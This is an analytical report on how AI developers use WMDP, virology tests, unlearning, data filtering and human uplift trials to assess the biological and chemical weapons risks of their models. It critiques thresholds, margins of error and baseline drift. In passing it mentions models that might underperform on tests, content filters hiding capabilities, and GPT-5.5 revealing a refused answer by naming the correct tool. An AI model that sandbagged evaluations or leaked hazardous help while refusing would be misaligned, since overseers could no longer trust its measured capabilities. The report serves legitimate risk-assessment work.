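Most of this work uses the same few sources for both the removal and the test. WMDP's writers drew biology questions from papers in the collection that O'Brien and colleagues later used to build their filter, so the filter is unusually good at finding the text behind those questions. O'Brien and colleagues also added scientific text to the final phase of training, partly to raise the unfiltered model's WMDP score. The added text gave the filter more to remove. Their result shows that filtering can keep a chosen body of knowledge out of a model. To block a real threat, a developer would first have to define it, and might miss documents that describe it in other terms.

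*EvoMU* (2026) and *GROM* (2026) use WMDP's own biology questions as the material that the model has to forget, and measure success by the drop in accuracy on WMDP biology. A low score can then be as misleading as a high score from contamination. Li and colleagues avoided this by keeping the questions out of RMU's training data, and they checked the result on their 122 private questions. Methods that train on the public questions need the same check.

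### What legitimate users lose

Removing hazardous biology also removes biology that doctors and vaccine researchers need. RMU reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy on ordinary virology exam questions to about the level of random guessing. In *Deep Ignorance*, the strong filter discarded 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training, although the classifier rated only 0.9% as more likely hazardous than not. So for every document rated probably hazardous, the filter also discarded about eight rated probably harmless. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, and expect better classifiers to reduce the waste.

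A filter could also remove parts of documents. *Bergson* (2026) introduces software for tracing what a model learned from which text. It trained a filtered *Deep Ignorance* model on hazardous papers and estimated how much each token contributed to the model's performance on WMDP biology. Leaving out the tokens the software picked raised the model's loss on the biology questions about 21 times as much as leaving out random tokens. A filter that removed individual tokens might keep most of a paper. But the change in loss was small, 0.062, and the experiment doesn't show how much useful biology would survive.

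Li and colleagues suggest giving the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users, such as virologists and security testers. The developer then has to check who those users are and run two models. Roland and colleagues found a cheaper way to vary access, using a single model. They add small modules to the model and train each mainly on one sensitive subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. The developer can switch a module off for ordinary users and leave it on for a virologist. With a module off, the model performed about as poorly on that subject as one trained without the text on it, and it was harder to restore the knowledge by retraining than with ordinary unlearning. Covering five combinations of subjects this way cost a fifth as much as training a separate filtered model for each. The method only works while the developer keeps the weights, since anyone who downloads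 the complete model gets the virology module too.

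## How Amazon, Meta and xAI use WMDP in risk assessments

Several developers now use WMDP to estimate how much hazardous knowledge a model has before they release it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve developers with a safety framework, including Amazon, Meta and xAI. All three have published WMDP scores, but in the assessments below, no particular score determined whether the company could release the model.

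### Amazon's assessment of Nova Premier

Amazon's framework sets a critical threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses it if its expert-level, interactive instruction would help a non-expert materially more than public tools or research, enough for them to reliably produce and deploy such a weapon. Amazon must then add safeguards or pause the release.

*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) applied this threshold to Amazon's most capable model at the time. It first compared Nova Premier with its predecessor, Nova Pro, on four automated tests.

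| Test | Nova Pro | Nova Premier |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 82% | 84% |
| WMDP chemistry | 63% | 66% |
| ProtocolQA | 34% | 48% |
| BioLP-bench | 10% | 23% |

ProtocolQA has 108 multiple-choice questions in which the model picks the correction for a deliberate error in a laboratory procedure. In BioLP-bench, the model has to find such an error and describe it in its own words, and a grader model marks the answer.

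Krishna and colleagues call the WMDP gains modest but reliable, but they give no margins of error. If the two models' results were unrelated, the standard-error formula would give a margin on the difference of about 2.9 points in biology and 6.6 in chemistry. With a correlation of 0.5 between their answers, the margins would still be 2.1 and 4.6 points, so both gains could be due to chance. The gains on the two procedure tests are larger than their margins. Nova Premier apparently knew little more than Nova Pro but was better at finding what had gone wrong in an experiment, which is closer to the kind of help the threshold describes.

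Krishna and colleagues also write that the WMDP scores are typical of leading models, which they say score between 40% and 90%. Zephyr-7B, the small model on which Li and colleagues tested unlearning, also scores in that range in both subjects.

Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, then selected 120 prompts on synthetic biology, microbiology and delivery systems and left out any question that appears word for word in WMDP. In a blind review, three experts scored each reply from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and safety.

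Nova Premier refused 17% of the prompts, partly deflected 18% and directly answered the other 65% (78 prompts). Experts had marked 44 of those 78 as prompts the model should definitely not answer. Krishna and colleagues report this as a 61% failure rate, which implies that the experts had marked about 72 prompts that way in total. The direct answers averaged 8.7 for accuracy, 6.6 for completeness and 4.2 for safety risk, where lower is safer. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed an ability that is "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological threats.

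The decision on weapons depended on that verdict. The WMDP scores couldn't have settled it, because a model that scores 84% in biology could be on either side of the threshold. The threshold concerns what a non-expert could do with the model, but Nemesys had experts judge written answers. Krishna and colleagues mention uplift studies among their methods but describe no experiment comparing novices with and without Nova Premier. They call the Nemesys study limited and exploratory.

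There is even less evidence outside biology. Nemesys's prompts didn't cover chemical weapons, so the 66% on WMDP is the only chemistry result, and no separate test covers radiological or nuclear weapons. METR also reviewed the model for Amazon, but only for its ability to automate AI research. It noticed that Amazon's content filters were running during some tests and recommended repeating those tests with the filters off, since a filter can hide what a model can do.

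Amazon's cybersecurity results show why knowledge scores need this kind of follow-up. Nova Premier answered more security questions correctly than Nova Pro but did no better on 40 practical hacking challenges. A filter also stopped the model partway through at least one challenge, so the result partly reflects Amazon's safeguards.

### Meta's comparison with three open models

Code World Model (CWM) is a 32-billion-parameter model for writing and analysing code. Meta planned to publish the model's weights, so it couldn't rely on filters that run on its own computers. Meta's framework describes outcomes to prevent, such as people with low or moderate skill obtaining medium-impact biological or chemical weapons. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, Meta assessed whether CWM was more capable than three models that anyone could already download. It didn't set a test score for any of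 the outcomes in the framework.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry | WMDP cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% ± 1.8 | 76.5% ± 4.2 | 70.5% ± 2.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% ± 2.0 | 65.9% ± 4.6 | 69.0% ± 2.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% ± 1.9 | 73.3% ± 4.3 | 61.4% ± 2.1 |
| CWM | 78.1% ± 2.3 | 64.6% ± 4.5 | 63.6% ± 2.2 |

The figures after the ± signs are 95% margins. For CWM in biology, the standard-error formula gives

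1.96 × √(0.781 × 0.219/1,273) ≈ 0.023,

or 2.3 points, the same as Meta's figure. For biology and chemistry, Meta used a bootstrap instead of the formula: a program draws a new set of questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. It does this 1,000 times and measures how much the scores vary. The two methods should agree when a model answers each question once. The bootstrap is more useful on tests that Meta ran several times, because it also covers variation between runs.

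Llama 4 Maverick outscored CWM by 8.3 points in biology, 11.9 in chemistry and 6.9 in cybersecurity, all well beyond the margins of error. CWM scored 2.2 points higher than gpt-oss-120b in cybersecurity, which is within the margin of error of about 3 points.

Refusals hardly affect the comparison. Only gpt-oss-120b refused any biology or chemistry questions. Even if it had correctly answered all seven chemistry questions it refused, its score would have risen only from 73.3% to 75.0%.

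CWM also trailed on harder tests. On SecureBio's test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, it scored 31.2% and gpt-oss-120b scored 48.1%. On a similar test of molecular biology, CWM scored 32.7% and gpt-oss-120b scored 47.4%. None of the four models took full control of any of ten practice machines in a hacking test. Meta concluded that CWM was unlikely to add meaningfully to existing risks, rated its risk "moderate" and released it.

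### Beam and its stated limits

Reflection used the same reasoning when it released Beam, its open-weight model. Its framework rates a model "Limited" if it doesn't materially widen the threat compared with similar open-weight models. Reflection gave Beam this rating for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

WMDP is the only benchmark in the chemical weapons part of Reflection's assessment, though that part also refers to an outside evaluation. Beam scored 62.4%, but Reflection writes that a multiple-choice score doesn't directly establish how useful a model would be for chemical misuse. It adds that WMDP doesn't test whether the model would give dangerous help in conversation or could combine its knowledge in a task with many steps.

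These limits also apply to reassuring conclusions. Reflection concludes that Beam's chemical knowledge "remains at the level of general, publicly available science". WMDP can't show that, because it leaves out the more dangerous material. Beam's score, near the bottom of the group, does support Reflection's other claim, that Beam knows no more of the tested chemistry than its competitors.

Reflection's trial with 20 novices also compared its model with a public one, Kimi K3. Every novice used a model, so the trial can't support Reflection's further conclusion that neither model materially helps novices.

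### Whether a model like those already public adds risk

Someone who can already download a stronger model gains little from a weaker one. Llama 4 Maverick's weights were already public and can't be recalled, so people could have kept using it even if Meta had kept CWM private, and programmers and researchers would have lost a useful model. This is a good argument for releasing CWM, which was clearly behind at least one public model on most of Meta's tests.

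This argument depends on the new model being no more useful to an attacker in any way that matters, and exam scores measure only part of that usefulness. CWM has 32 billion parameters and Qwen3-Coder has 480 billion, so CWM needs much less memory to run. A model that refuses less can also be more useful to an attacker than one that knows more. Meta reports refusal rates for exam-style questions, which rarely trigger refusals.

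An attacker can also retrain an open model. Meta tested the models as released because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. The comparison therefore does not cover what retrained models could do, though Meta says it intends to test retraining in future.

A more basic objection is that the baseline rises with every stronger release. It would stay where it was if all developers released only models no better than the best public one. But once one company releases a stronger model, every other company can point to it, so the least cautious developer sets the limit for all of them.

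The baseline can also rise without any new model clearly exceeding it. Suppose a comparison has a 6-point margin of error, and each new model is really 3 points better than the best public one. Each developer can truthfully report no clear difference, but after five releases the best public model is 15 points better than the original one.

Scores on SecureBio's tests show how far the baseline has risen. On the pathogen test, the highest score in Meta's comparison was gpt-oss-120b's 48.1%. In Reflection's comparison, which also included gpt-oss-120b, 13 models scored between 48.3% and 61%. The two companies may have used different editions of the test, but gpt-oss-120b's score in Meta's comparison is close to the bottom of Reflection's range. On the molecular biology test, Beam scored 48.5%, which ranked eighth in Reflection's comparison and would have ranked first in Meta's.

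Beam had the highest score on the pathogen test, one point ahead of three models and less than a point ahead of a fourth. That lead is far too small to show that Beam is better, and Reflection's "Limited" rating is consistent with its rules. But a developer could make the same argument for the next model that leads by a point.

WMDP shows much less of this rise. The top chemistry score was 76.5% in Meta's comparison and 78.2% in Reflection's, though the two companies scored the answers differently. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in such benchmarks are no longer informative and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult ones. A developer that compared models only on WMDP could therefore miss a real increase in ability.

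Developers could limit the drift by comparing every new model with a fixed group from a chosen date, or by adding a limit that doesn't depend on other models. Amazon's threshold only partly limits the drift, because it counts help beyond what public tools provide. If those tools include open-weight models, the threshold rises whenever one of them improves. Comparing a new model with public ones also doesn't show whether the public ones are safe. If they already give attackers substantial help, an equally capable new model may add little to a risk that is already too high.

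### xAI's frameworks and model cards

xAI relies more on controlling what its models answer. In the December 2025 version of its framework, xAI (2025) named WMDP among its tests, along with BioLP-bench, the hacking test Cybench and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers practical laboratory problems. It set no limit on any of these scores. Its only numerical limit for biological and chemical weapons concerned answers: a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions in an internal test that xAI had developed with SecureBio.

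A model could score 100% on WMDP and still meet that limit if its filters worked. The protection depends on how the answers are distributed, which the limit doesn't specify. If a model always answers the same 5% of questions and never the rest, an attacker gains nothing by asking again. But if every question has an independent 5% chance of being answered on each attempt, someone who tries 20 wordings of a question gets at least one answer 64% of the time.

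xAI said it planned to add limits tied to other benchmarks. Instead, in the version that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) dropped the 1-in-20 limit and the names of the benchmarks. The company now says that it reviews risk tiers, without giving a score for any of them, and that its final decision reflects an overall judgment of the evidence. The current framework therefore has no numerical limit on either capability or harmful answers.

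xAI still publishes WMDP scores in its system cards, which it calls model cards. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) gives the following results, which xAI measured before applying safeguards.

| Test | Grok 4 | Grok 4.20 | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 87% | 91% | 61% |
| WMDP chemistry | 83% | 90% | 43% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 79% | 91% | – |
| VCT | 55% | 54% | 22% |
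| ProtocolQA | 76% | 79% | 79% |
| CloningScenarios (genetic cloning) | 45% | 67% | 60% |
| Cybench | 43% | 53% | – |

All three WMDP scores are now close to the highest a model could reach if the answer key is about as error-prone as MMLU's. This includes the cybersecurity score, which had by far the most room to rise in 2024. Grok 4.20 improved on WMDP's biology exam questions but not on VCT's practical virology problems.

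The human baseline would make a poor threshold. GPT-4 had already exceeded it in biology and chemistry in 2024, and xAI notes that such baselines probably understate what experts can do in their own specialities. xAI also writes that Grok 4.20 does worse than people on CloningScenarios, although its table shows the model scoring 7 points higher.

xAI says that it introduced filters for restricted biological and chemical knowledge in response to these results. This is the closest any of the four companies came to acting on a WMDP score, but xAI doesn't say which result prompted the filters or what score would require stronger ones, and its framework had already described such filters in December. It writes that they refuse almost all direct requests, without giving a rate to compare with the 1-in-20 limit then in force. For cyberattacks, xAI based its conclusion on Cybench, where Grok 4.20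 did not exceed the best existing models. The 12-point rise on WMDP cybersecurity played no stated part.

*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts xAI among the companies that say their best models might have dangerous biological abilities but that safeguards keep the models from causing harm. On that argument, safety depends mainly on how well the safeguards work, which WMDP doesn't measure. xAI has since reported more safeguard tests in *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), which says that Grok 4.6 did best of the models tested by an outside firm, LatchBio, at refusing hazardous and disguised biology tasks while still completing routine ones.

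xAI still uses WMDP. Its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and its model card for Grok 4.6 both have a section on the benchmark, and the Grok 4.6 card also covers newer tests such as BioUseBench.

### Prompts, settings and comparable scores

| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity | How the model answered | Margins published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 84% | 66% | – | Not stated | No |
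| CWM | 78.1% | 64.6% | 63.6% | In writing, with room to reason | Yes |
| Grok 4.20 | 91% | 90% | 91% | Not stated | No |
| Beam | – | 62.4% | – | Letter probabilities, without reasoning | No |

Meta allowed every model up to 65,536 tokens of output and used the settings that each developer recommended. When a model formatted its answer badly, another language model extracted the choice. Reflection instead used a zero-shot prompt and read the probabilities of the answer letters. Neither xAI nor Krishna and colleagues state their WMDP prompts, so outsiders can't repeat their tests exactly.

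Such choices can change scores by more than the difference between two models. Meta tested CWM on four other biology tests with six system prompts (standing instructions that come before the question). The best prompt beat the worst by 3.5 to 5.1 points, more than Nova Premier's lead over Nova Pro on either part of WMDP. Using no system prompt gave the best results on two of the four tests and tied for the best on a third.

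Scores within Meta's table or within Reflection's are reasonably comparable because one team tested all the models in each table under a common procedure. Only large gaps are informative when comparing scores from different companies. Grok 4.20's 90% in chemistry is so far above the other scores that different test settings are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Nova Premier, CWM and Beam scored within 4 points of one another, and each score has a sampling margin of more than 4 points, even before accounting for differences in method.

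Other shared test names can mislead readers in the same way. Amazon's version of ProtocolQA had 108 questions and Meta's had 82. If every company also tested one widely available model, such as gpt-oss-120b, under its own settings and published the score, readers could see how much of a gap between companies' results came from their testing methods.

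## How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind judge that a risk threshold is reached

HLE scores belong in a system card's capability table, where the developer compares a new model with older ones and with competitors' models. In the card's risk assessment, the developer decides whether the model has reached a threshold in its safety framework. The biology tests that OpenAI and Anthropic describe there don't include HLE. It would be a poor choice because it leaves out questions about weapons of mass destruction and consists largely of mathematics.

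### The thresholds for biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. One of them, CB-1, covers weapons that already exist. According to *CB Threat Models*, a page of notes on Hugo Bowne-Anderson's website, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results.

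Anthropic's CB-2 threshold covers new chemical and biological weapons. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a service that tracks changes to companies' documents, records that Anthropic reworded this threshold. The earlier version concerned a model's ability to assist expert-backed teams with moderate resources. The new version requires that a model be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. This looks harder to meet, because a model could save a team of experts months of work without replacing any of them, but Anthropic calls the change a clarification. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, although it thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It called the judgment much less clear than for earlier models.

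OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model "High" in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) explains that this level concerns known threats. To test for the level above, "Critical", OpenAI has asked experts whether a model helps them design new threats. OpenAI gives priority to biological tests and uses them to rate the whole category because it considers biological attacks potentially more severe, so the rating is a weaker measure of chemical risk.

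Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In 2025, the level for these weapons was the ability to substantially help people with limited resources cause mass harm. The company also sets lower alert thresholds, so that its tests give a warning before a model reaches a critical level.

These thresholds describe what people could do with a model's help, not a test score, so each company has to use its test results to argue whether people could do those things.

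### Ruling out and ruling in

A tester can rule out a danger by showing that a model lacks something the danger requires. To rule a danger in, the tester has to show that the model really can give the dangerous help. A written virology test is suited to ruling out, for the same reason as WMDP: a model needs the knowledge to be dangerous, but the knowledge alone isn't enough. (A low score counts only if the model tried to do well.)

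Suppose that one in ten new models could give dangerous help, and that 99% of those models would pass an easy test, along with 20% of the harmless ones. A model that fails the test then has only about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, so the tester can clear it. If a model passes, the chance is 35%, which is too high for the tester to clear it but doesn't prove that it is dangerous.

Now suppose models improve and 98% of the harmless ones also pass. A pass then leaves the chance that a model is dangerous at 10%, the same as before the test. The test can still clear weak models that fail it, but it can't show which strong models are dangerous.

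A test therefore stops being useful for ruling out a risk once ordinary models score above the bar. This can happen long before scores approach the maximum, for example if the bar is at 22% and the maximum at 100%.

Some tests have both a lower and an upper bound. Anthropic set these with help from outside partners for a set of six computational biology tasks. A model that scores below the lower bound probably can't do the work. A score between the bounds is inconclusive, so the company has to look for other evidence.

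### The Virology Capabilities Test and its expert baseline

Several developers use the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio built to measure the practical knowledge needed in a virology laboratory. Many of its 322 questions include an image, and many are about why an experiment failed or what to do next. The test covers methods that an attacker could also use, such as isolating and genetically altering viruses, but leaves out clearly hazardous material.

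The version that Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4 requires the model to select every correct statement in a list, as in SecureBio's pathogen test. Experts averaged 22.1%, and Anthropic used this average as the threshold score for the test.

The strict marking explains much of why specialists get nearly four-fifths of the questions wrong. Someone who judges a single statement correctly 74% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, gets all five statements in a question right only 22% of the time. A virologist who scores 22% could therefore be right about most individual points. In the laboratory, they could also look things up, ask a colleague or repeat the experiment.

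The human baseline on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) varies with the questions used and how the answers are marked. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives an average human score of 40% on 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio. Reflection used only the 107 questions without images from a 279-question version, and gives an expert score of 21.1% on those. The two companies probably also marked the answers differently. A model's VCT score is therefore comparable only with a human baseline for the same questions and marking.

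Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic released before Opus 4, already exceeded the expert average of 22.1%, so Anthropic called the test saturated in May 2025. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and did better than every expert who had taken the test. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only earlier model in SecureBio's tests to do so.

SecureBio gives a margin of 0.3 points for the 52.0% score, which can only reflect how much the score varied when SecureBio repeated the same questions at least ten times. The sampling margin for 322 questions is larger, up to about 5 points.

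Scores can still rise above 52%, so VCT can show that one model knows more practical virology than another. But it can't show whether a model that outscores every expert is dangerous, because nobody has shown how high a model must score before its help would let a novice succeed in a laboratory.

### Claude Opus 4 and the move to ASL-3

In 2025 Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic says that at ASL-2 it trains a model to refuse dangerous weapons requests and protects the weights against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 requires stronger protection against misuse and theft, enough to resist sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Sonnet 3.7 didn't need these safeguards, but that the company began preparing them because it expected that a coming model might need them.

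In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 and the more capable Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. Opus 4 was Anthropic's first model at that level.

Part of the evidence was an uplift trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use only basic internet resources, while the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans using a detailed scheme that covered the main steps. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven developers, lists this trial for Anthropic and none for the other six, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

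This trial is closer to the threshold than an exam is, because it measures what people achieve with the model. But it only assesses plans on paper, and the groups were small. If the scores within each group had a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between two groups of nine would have a margin of error of about 18 points. A trial of this size can detect a large effect but can't measure a moderate one precisely.

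Anthropic also ran a range of other tests for the Opus 4 system card, with mixed results.

| Test | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | What Anthropic concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1, best of five attempts | 0.83 | 0.55 | More concern about Opus 4 |
| Long virology task 2, five attempts | 0.720 | 0.635 | More concern about Opus 4 |
| Questions on biological weapons answered better than experts | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 | Well below the bar of 27 |
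| VCT | Above experts | Above experts | Saturated |
| Four tests of laboratory biology skills | Human level on three | Close to human level | Bar of all four not reached |

The long virology tasks required the model to design genetic sequences and write laboratory protocols. The two models differed most clearly on these tasks, mainly because Opus 4 was better at designing sequences. On the 33 weapons questions, Opus 4 did no better than Sonnet 4 and answered one fewer correctly than Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic considered the human experts' marking of those answers unreliable.

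How Anthropic counted repeated attempts also affects how alarming the results look. On the first virology task, it took the best of five attempts. On a test of unusual biological knowledge, it used the average, which was 0.45 for Opus 4, rather than the best of 30 attempts, which was 0.81. It reasoned that an attacker couldn't tell which of the 30 answers was right. The same argument might apply to parts of the virology tasks, since a novice who receives five protocols doesn't know which one will work. Taking the best of five is more cautious and suits a test meant to rule out danger, but it gives a high estimate of the help a novice would get.

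None of this showed that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and Anthropic wrote that it had not yet determined whether the model needed ASL-3. It applied the stronger safeguards because its policy required them unless it had established that a model was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic was satisfied that Sonnet 4 remained below the threshold, but it couldn't say the same of Opus 4. It later said it could no longer confidently rule out that its best model would help someone with a basic science background who tried to develop such weapons.

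The rule requires Anthropic to apply stronger safeguards unless it can show that a model is safe without them. This makes sense when the possible harm is very large and the tests are weak. Poor tests lead to stronger safeguards, which gives the company a reason to develop better tests. If Anthropic instead needed proof of danger before acting, poor tests would favour release with weaker safeguards.

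The safeguards this rule requires can block legitimate biologists, though Anthropic said it aimed the new ones narrowly at weapons-related tasks. Once a company has applied safeguards, it also has less reason to find out whether the model needed them. More than a year later, in its summary of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic (2026) still wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passed the threshold for known weapons.

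Anthropic used other evidence to rule out the next level, ASL-4, which concerned help for experts working on new threats. A bioengineering and biosecurity expert spent two days red-teaming versions of the model, which means deliberately trying to get dangerous help from them. The expert found some uplift in at least one place, but about as much overall as Sonnet 3.7 gave. A single expert can find serious abilities that no exam covers, but another expert might have asked different questions, and two days is a short time to look for abilities that a research team could use over months.

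### ChatGPT agent and OpenAI's precautionary "High"

Two months later, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run programs to carry out a user's request. OpenAI treated the agent as "High" in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

Its main written tests had expert baselines.

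| Test | Expert baseline | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions | 40% (average) | Above, but no better than earlier models |
| Protocol troubleshooting, 108 open questions | 54% (consensus), 42% (median) | Below both |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | 80% (consensus), 63% (80th percentile) | Between the two |

The protocol questions come from ProtocolQA, the test of faulty laboratory procedures that Amazon also used. OpenAI removed the answer options, so the model had to work out the correction itself. It also had 19 scientists with doctorates and laboratory experience answer the questions. ChatGPT agent scored higher than OpenAI's earlier models but lower than the median scientist. On the virology set, it scored higher than the average expert. Whether a model is "above expert level" therefore depends on the test and on which experts' score the company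 chooses for comparison.

OpenAI also used long-form questions, which ask for written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. A language model marked the answers using detailed marking schemes, and OpenAI checked its marks against those of a biosecurity expert. ChatGPT agent scored above 20% at every stage. OpenAI doesn't report how experts score on these questions, so it's hard to tell whether these scores are high.

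Web access made the scores harder to interpret. OpenAI had previously reported that o3 with browsing scored 43% on the protocol questions, but the figure fell after OpenAI removed more leaked answers. A high score from browsing can still be relevant to a risk assessment, because an attacker can browse too and would benefit from a model that quickly finds the right obscure paper. SecureBio tested this ability with ten questions that depended mainly on searching the literature and that o3 usually got wrong. ChatGPT agent answered four of them correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3.

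Seven outside experts then spent three to five hours each using a version of the model. They rated its success at about 7.7 out of 10 on the tasks they tried. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. They were less worried about beginners, who would still need practical skill and judgment. The model also gave wrong details that could set a partly experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars.

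The experts saw the most benefit for people with more training than the novice in OpenAI's threshold, and the written tests didn't show a clear jump over earlier models. OpenAI mainly argued that its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and that a series of small improvements could carry a model across it even if no single improvement looked important.

This argument is a good answer to gradual drift, which also affects comparisons with public models. Anthropic had noticed the same problem in the Opus 4 card, where it declined to treat a similar score on one test as strong evidence because gradual changes can hide the crossing of a threshold. But the argument doesn't show where the threshold is, so OpenAI could have applied it one model earlier or later. OpenAI treated the main reasoning version of GPT-5 as "High" on the same precautionary grounds, according to that model's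 system card.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Neither company had evidence from a large experiment in which novices did laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reported such an experiment. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without language models and 77 to use it with them. The second group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, with safety filters off. The trial therefore tested some of the help that Anthropic had been unable to rule out.

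Participants worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The experiment centered on a sequence of three tasks that model producing a virus from its genetic code: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and making a virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells.

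Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. People with models were 0.79 times as likely to succeed, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The main result is therefore compatible with models either seriously hindering people or more than doubling their success rate.

The interval is wide because few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, and experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the rate seen without models, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so finding no significant difference is weak evidence that no difference exists.

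Other results slightly favoured the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded and 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. People with models also finished this task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

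To use this extra information, Hong and colleagues later fitted a statistical model that pools results across tasks and allows for differences in skill between participants. It estimates that language models make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with a probability of about 86% that the effect is positive. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance. The result suggests a modest benefit and makes a very large average benefit unlikely.

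Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their scores on three written tests (VCT, ProtocolQA and a test of DNA assembly), which would have led most readers to expect the models to help novices more. They suggest that novices couldn't draw out or use what the models knew. Experts write VCT questions, describing the problem in the right technical terms and including the relevant details. A novice may not know which details matter and can't easily recognise a wrong answer. Many VCT questions also include images, but 40% of the participants with models never uploaded one.

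The models often proposed wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. People with models asked for materials sooner than people without them but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single language model, perhaps because video shows how to handle cells better than text does. Heavier use of the models didn't predict success in the cell-growing task.

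The trial also suggested that hands-on skill is not always a strong barrier. More than half of the people without AI models managed to grow cells, which experts had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher.

The study's limitations could lead it to overstate or understate the risk. A real attacker would face more obstacles than the participants, who didn't have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials and did the tasks separately instead of carrying out one project from start to finish. But a determined attacker could also practise for longer than the participants, who had only four hours of training in using language models and could work only during sessions. The models date from mid-2025, and later ones make fewer mistakes on many of these subjects. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

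The trial doesn't show that Anthropic and OpenAI were wrong to be cautious. Under their policies, they had to judge whether they could confidently rule out significant help, and a 1.4-fold estimate with an upper limit of 2.6 doesn't rule it out. But the trial gives reason not to assume that a novice can do what an expert can just because the model they use beats experts on VCT.

### Tests of stronger models in 2026

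Written tests can no longer show that the best models are below a risk threshold, so testers have moved towards longer tasks and more work with experts. For GPT-5.5, SecureBio added tests in which the model works as an agent. In one, it designs DNA fragments and writes the program for a laboratory robot, and in another it uses specialised biological AI models to design proteins. GPT-5.5 did about as well as other leading models on these tests, but it refused so many of the protein tasks that SecureBio could draw few conclusions.

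Refusals made comparisons harder on the written tests too. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of SecureBio's questions on dangerous human pathogens. SecureBio therefore also calculates accuracy on only the questions that a model answers, and Opus 4 beat GPT-5.5 on this measure. This avoids treating a refusal as a lack of knowledge, but the few questions that Opus 4 answered may have been easier than the rest. GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task but still revealed the answer by naming the right tool while describing a safer alternative.

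Three SecureBio experts also questioned versions of GPT-5.5 for about 22 hours in total. They found that it tended to discuss dangerous topics in general terms and withhold practical detail, which probably limits its value to novices. They remained concerned that it could help experts plan. This danger differs from the one in OpenAI's "High" threshold, and a test built around novices would not detect it.

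Anthropic ran several studies with people for Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. *Section 2* of the notes on Bowne-Anderson's website summarises them. In one trial, people wrote virology protocols with a model's help, and reviewers counted the critical failures, meaning mistakes serious enough to ruin the work. Protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, 5.6 with Opus 4.5 and 6.6 with the newer Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Mythos Preview, the newest model, helped most, but a protocol with four critical failures would still not work. Opus 4.6 did worse than its predecessor, which suggests that such averages are noisy.

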